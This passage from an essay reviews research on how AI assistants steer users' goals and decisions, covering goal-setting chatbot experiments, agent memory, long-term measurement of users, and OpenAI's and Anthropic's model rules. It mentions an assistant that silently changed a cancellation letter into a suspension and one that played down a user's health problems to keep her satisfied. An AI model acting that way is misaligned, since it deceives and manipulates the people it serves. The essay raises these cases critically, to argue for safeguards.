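In *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, Koralus (2025) argues that assistants should ask open questions, as Socrates did, because arranging people's choices for them could lead to "autocomplete for life". He recognises that people facing more decisions than they can handle need help, and thinks good questions could help them while leaving the judgement to them. He does not test this idea. An assistant's questions can also steer people. For example, asking Joan "Who could cover Ray's shift?" leads her away from wondering how Ray is.

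Two experiments have compared ways of helping people set goals. In *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots*, Schimpf, Maier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 543 people in the UK to one of five chatbots and had them choose a personal goal, such as running a marathon or learning a programming language, and plan when and how to act on it. The simplest chatbot gave fixed instructions, and the others guided people step by step. Some of these also gave three examples tailored to the person at each stage, some asked follow-up questions about missing details, such as "When exactly do you want to achieve it?", and some did both.

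| Chatbot | How specific the goal was (0–4) | Quality of the plan (0–4) | Commitment (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed instructions | 2.15 | 0.85 | 4.22 |
| Step-by-step guidance | 2.74 | 2.11 | 4.06 |
| Guidance and suggestions | 2.63 | 1.79 | 3.93 |
| Guidance and follow-up questions | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.96 |
| Guidance, suggestions and questions | 3.62 | 3.24 | 3.96 |

Follow-up questions made goals more specific and plans better, while suggestions added no benefit over guidance alone. This suggests that an assistant can help people set goals without proposing any. But none of the chatbots made people more committed, and both commitment and the intention to act were highest, on average, among people who got only the fixed instructions. The researchers didn't check what people went on to do, and it may be easier to feel committed to a vague goal like "get fit" than to a specific one like running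 at seven on Monday morning.

Schimpf, Voigt and Bohné (2026), in *AI-Assisted Goal Setting Improves Goal Progress Through Social Accountability*, did follow people up. They randomly assigned 517 working adults in the UK and the US to set three career goals after talking to an AI coach called Leon, after answering a written questionnaire on much the same topics, or without help. Leon ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet and asked people about their background, what energised them and their priorities before helping them word their goals. The conversations lasted 22 minutes on average, and the questionnaire took at least 20.

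Two weeks later, the 323 people still in the analysis rated their progress on a seven-point scale, averaging 3.45 with the coach, 3.34 with the questionnaire and 3.02 with no help. The coach did better than no help by a third of a standard deviation, but its lead over the questionnaire was small enough to be due to chance.

People who had talked to Leon felt more accountable for their progress, and the researchers conclude that a coach adds this accountability to written reflection. Their statistical analysis links accountability to progress, but progress hardly differed between the coach and the questionnaire, so there was little difference for accountability to explain. The coach also made no difference to how far people pursued their goals out of interest and personal values rather than pressure. Feeling answerable to a chatbot could even be an unwelcome influence. Joan, for example, might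 keep the evening openings going because she dreads telling it that she has given up.

Chi and colleagues found that people felt much less ownership of goals an AI had written for them. The two experiments by Schimpf and colleagues didn't compare questions with AI-written goals, so they don't show that questions would restore that ownership. But they suggest that a form without AI gives people much of the benefit. Someone worried about being steered towards a goal seems better off spending twenty minutes on such a form, though someone who never finishes forms might get more from Leon.

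### Changes to the assistant itself

Developers can also change what an assistant stores, offers and sends. An agent's memory is an obvious place to start, because the agent can keep acting on a preference it recorded long ago, even if that preference has changed or was mistaken. Joan should be able to read, correct and delete the agent's notes. Each note should include the date, Joan's own words, and whether she or the agent first proposed the goal. "Joan is committed to evening openings" would become "Agreed on 14 January to try evening openings, which the chatbot suggested".

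No published study seems to have tested whether such controls reduce an assistant's influence. The choice-blindness experiments suggest that people would miss many errors and come to believe some of them, which is a good reason to keep the user's own words beside the agent's interpretation. Reviewing a year of notes would be tedious, so the agent could show each note just before acting on it, for example by asking in September whether Joan still wants her Fridays free.

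Offering several options could help earlier, before a suggestion narrows what the user considers, but only if the options really differ. A fourth reply to Ray about the rota would only have given Joan more to read. "Call Ray" would have been a better addition, even though it would have left the program with nothing to write.

Marking altered content is less of a burden, because the mark appears only when the text departs from the request. In Yang's experiment, a line above the silently altered letter saying "This suspends your investment instead of cancelling it" would have given people a reason to stop. Repeating the experiment with that line would show how many of those who sent the letter had misread it and how many preferred a suspension. An assistant that changes a decision without saying so can't be relied on to add the mark, so a separate program should compare the request with the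 result. The program would sometimes flag harmless changes of tone, and people would learn to ignore it if that happened too often.

### Measuring users over months

Developers usually evaluate an assistant by rating its answers. *Long-term Measurements*, an August 2026 paper, argues that they should also measure what happens to the people who use it. One message that mentions feeling low may mean little, but a growing number over several months could be a warning that developers would miss if they only rated each answer separately.

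The researchers want language-model developers to borrow methods from psychology. Established questionnaires measure people's values, loneliness, well-being and dependence on technology, and newer ones measure attachment to chatbots. Developers could use these in randomised trials that last for weeks or months, and could also study ordinary use or simulate long relationships with an assistant. The researchers also discuss estimating people's psychological state from what they write, instead of giving them questionnaires, but warn that such estimates are weak and depend on context.

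Long trials are expensive, and people drop out of them. Those who stay may behave differently because they know researchers are reading their conversations, and people who mind being watched may never join. Following ordinary users would raise greater privacy concerns, since a company would need to keep records of their moods and values to detect a change.

The researchers also want these measurements to guide how developers train assistants. Rewarding an assistant for its users' satisfaction months later could recreate the incentive that Carroll and colleagues identified. It would be safer to keep the measurements out of the reward and use them to decide whether to release a version. Choosing between versions can also reward drift in what users want, but this would be easier to detect if developers compared users with people who don't have the assistant and asked both groups what they want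 as well as how satisfied they are.

Measurement doesn't stop an assistant from influencing anyone. It could stop developers from mistaking that influence for success, as they might with Joan's newsletter.

### What developers' own rules promise

The largest AI companies publish rules for how their models should treat people. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, from October 2026, reorganises the company's rules around five values, including human agency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes this value as strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves. A new subsection of the spec covers how a model should use conversations and memories to work out what someone intends and prefers.

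That guidance is directly relevant to Joan's agent, which has to decide whether a note from January still outweighs what she says in September. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, considers the new version similar to the old one in practice and complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in hard cases. Joan's case would be hard if she had asked the agent in January not to let her give up.

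Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, accepts reliance on the assistant if the person would endorse it on reflection. This condition, like Kanwal and Tran's similar one, would not have protected Alice. The constitution also treats any influence that Claude wouldn't be comfortable disclosing as a sign that something has gone wrong. This disclosure test works better, because an assistant would hardly be comfortable telling Alice that it had played down her health problems to keep her satisfied. But the test misses any influence that the model doesn't detect, such as a habit of suggesting long newsletters.

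All of these statements describe what the companies want. OpenAI says its current models don't yet fully reflect the updated rules, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI更新《模型规范》* (2026), a Chinese news report. OpenAI's earlier announcement, *sharing the latest model spec*, describes collecting difficult prompts to test how well its models follow each principle. Such tests can show whether a model avoids promoting an agenda in its answers, but not whether people who use it for a year make more of their own decisions.

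OpenAI could find out when it trains its next models on the new rules. It could give the new version to a random half of a group of volunteers and leave the rest with the old one. Six months later, it could ask both groups to make a few decisions without an assistant, and compare their choices and reasons with what they had said they wanted at the start.
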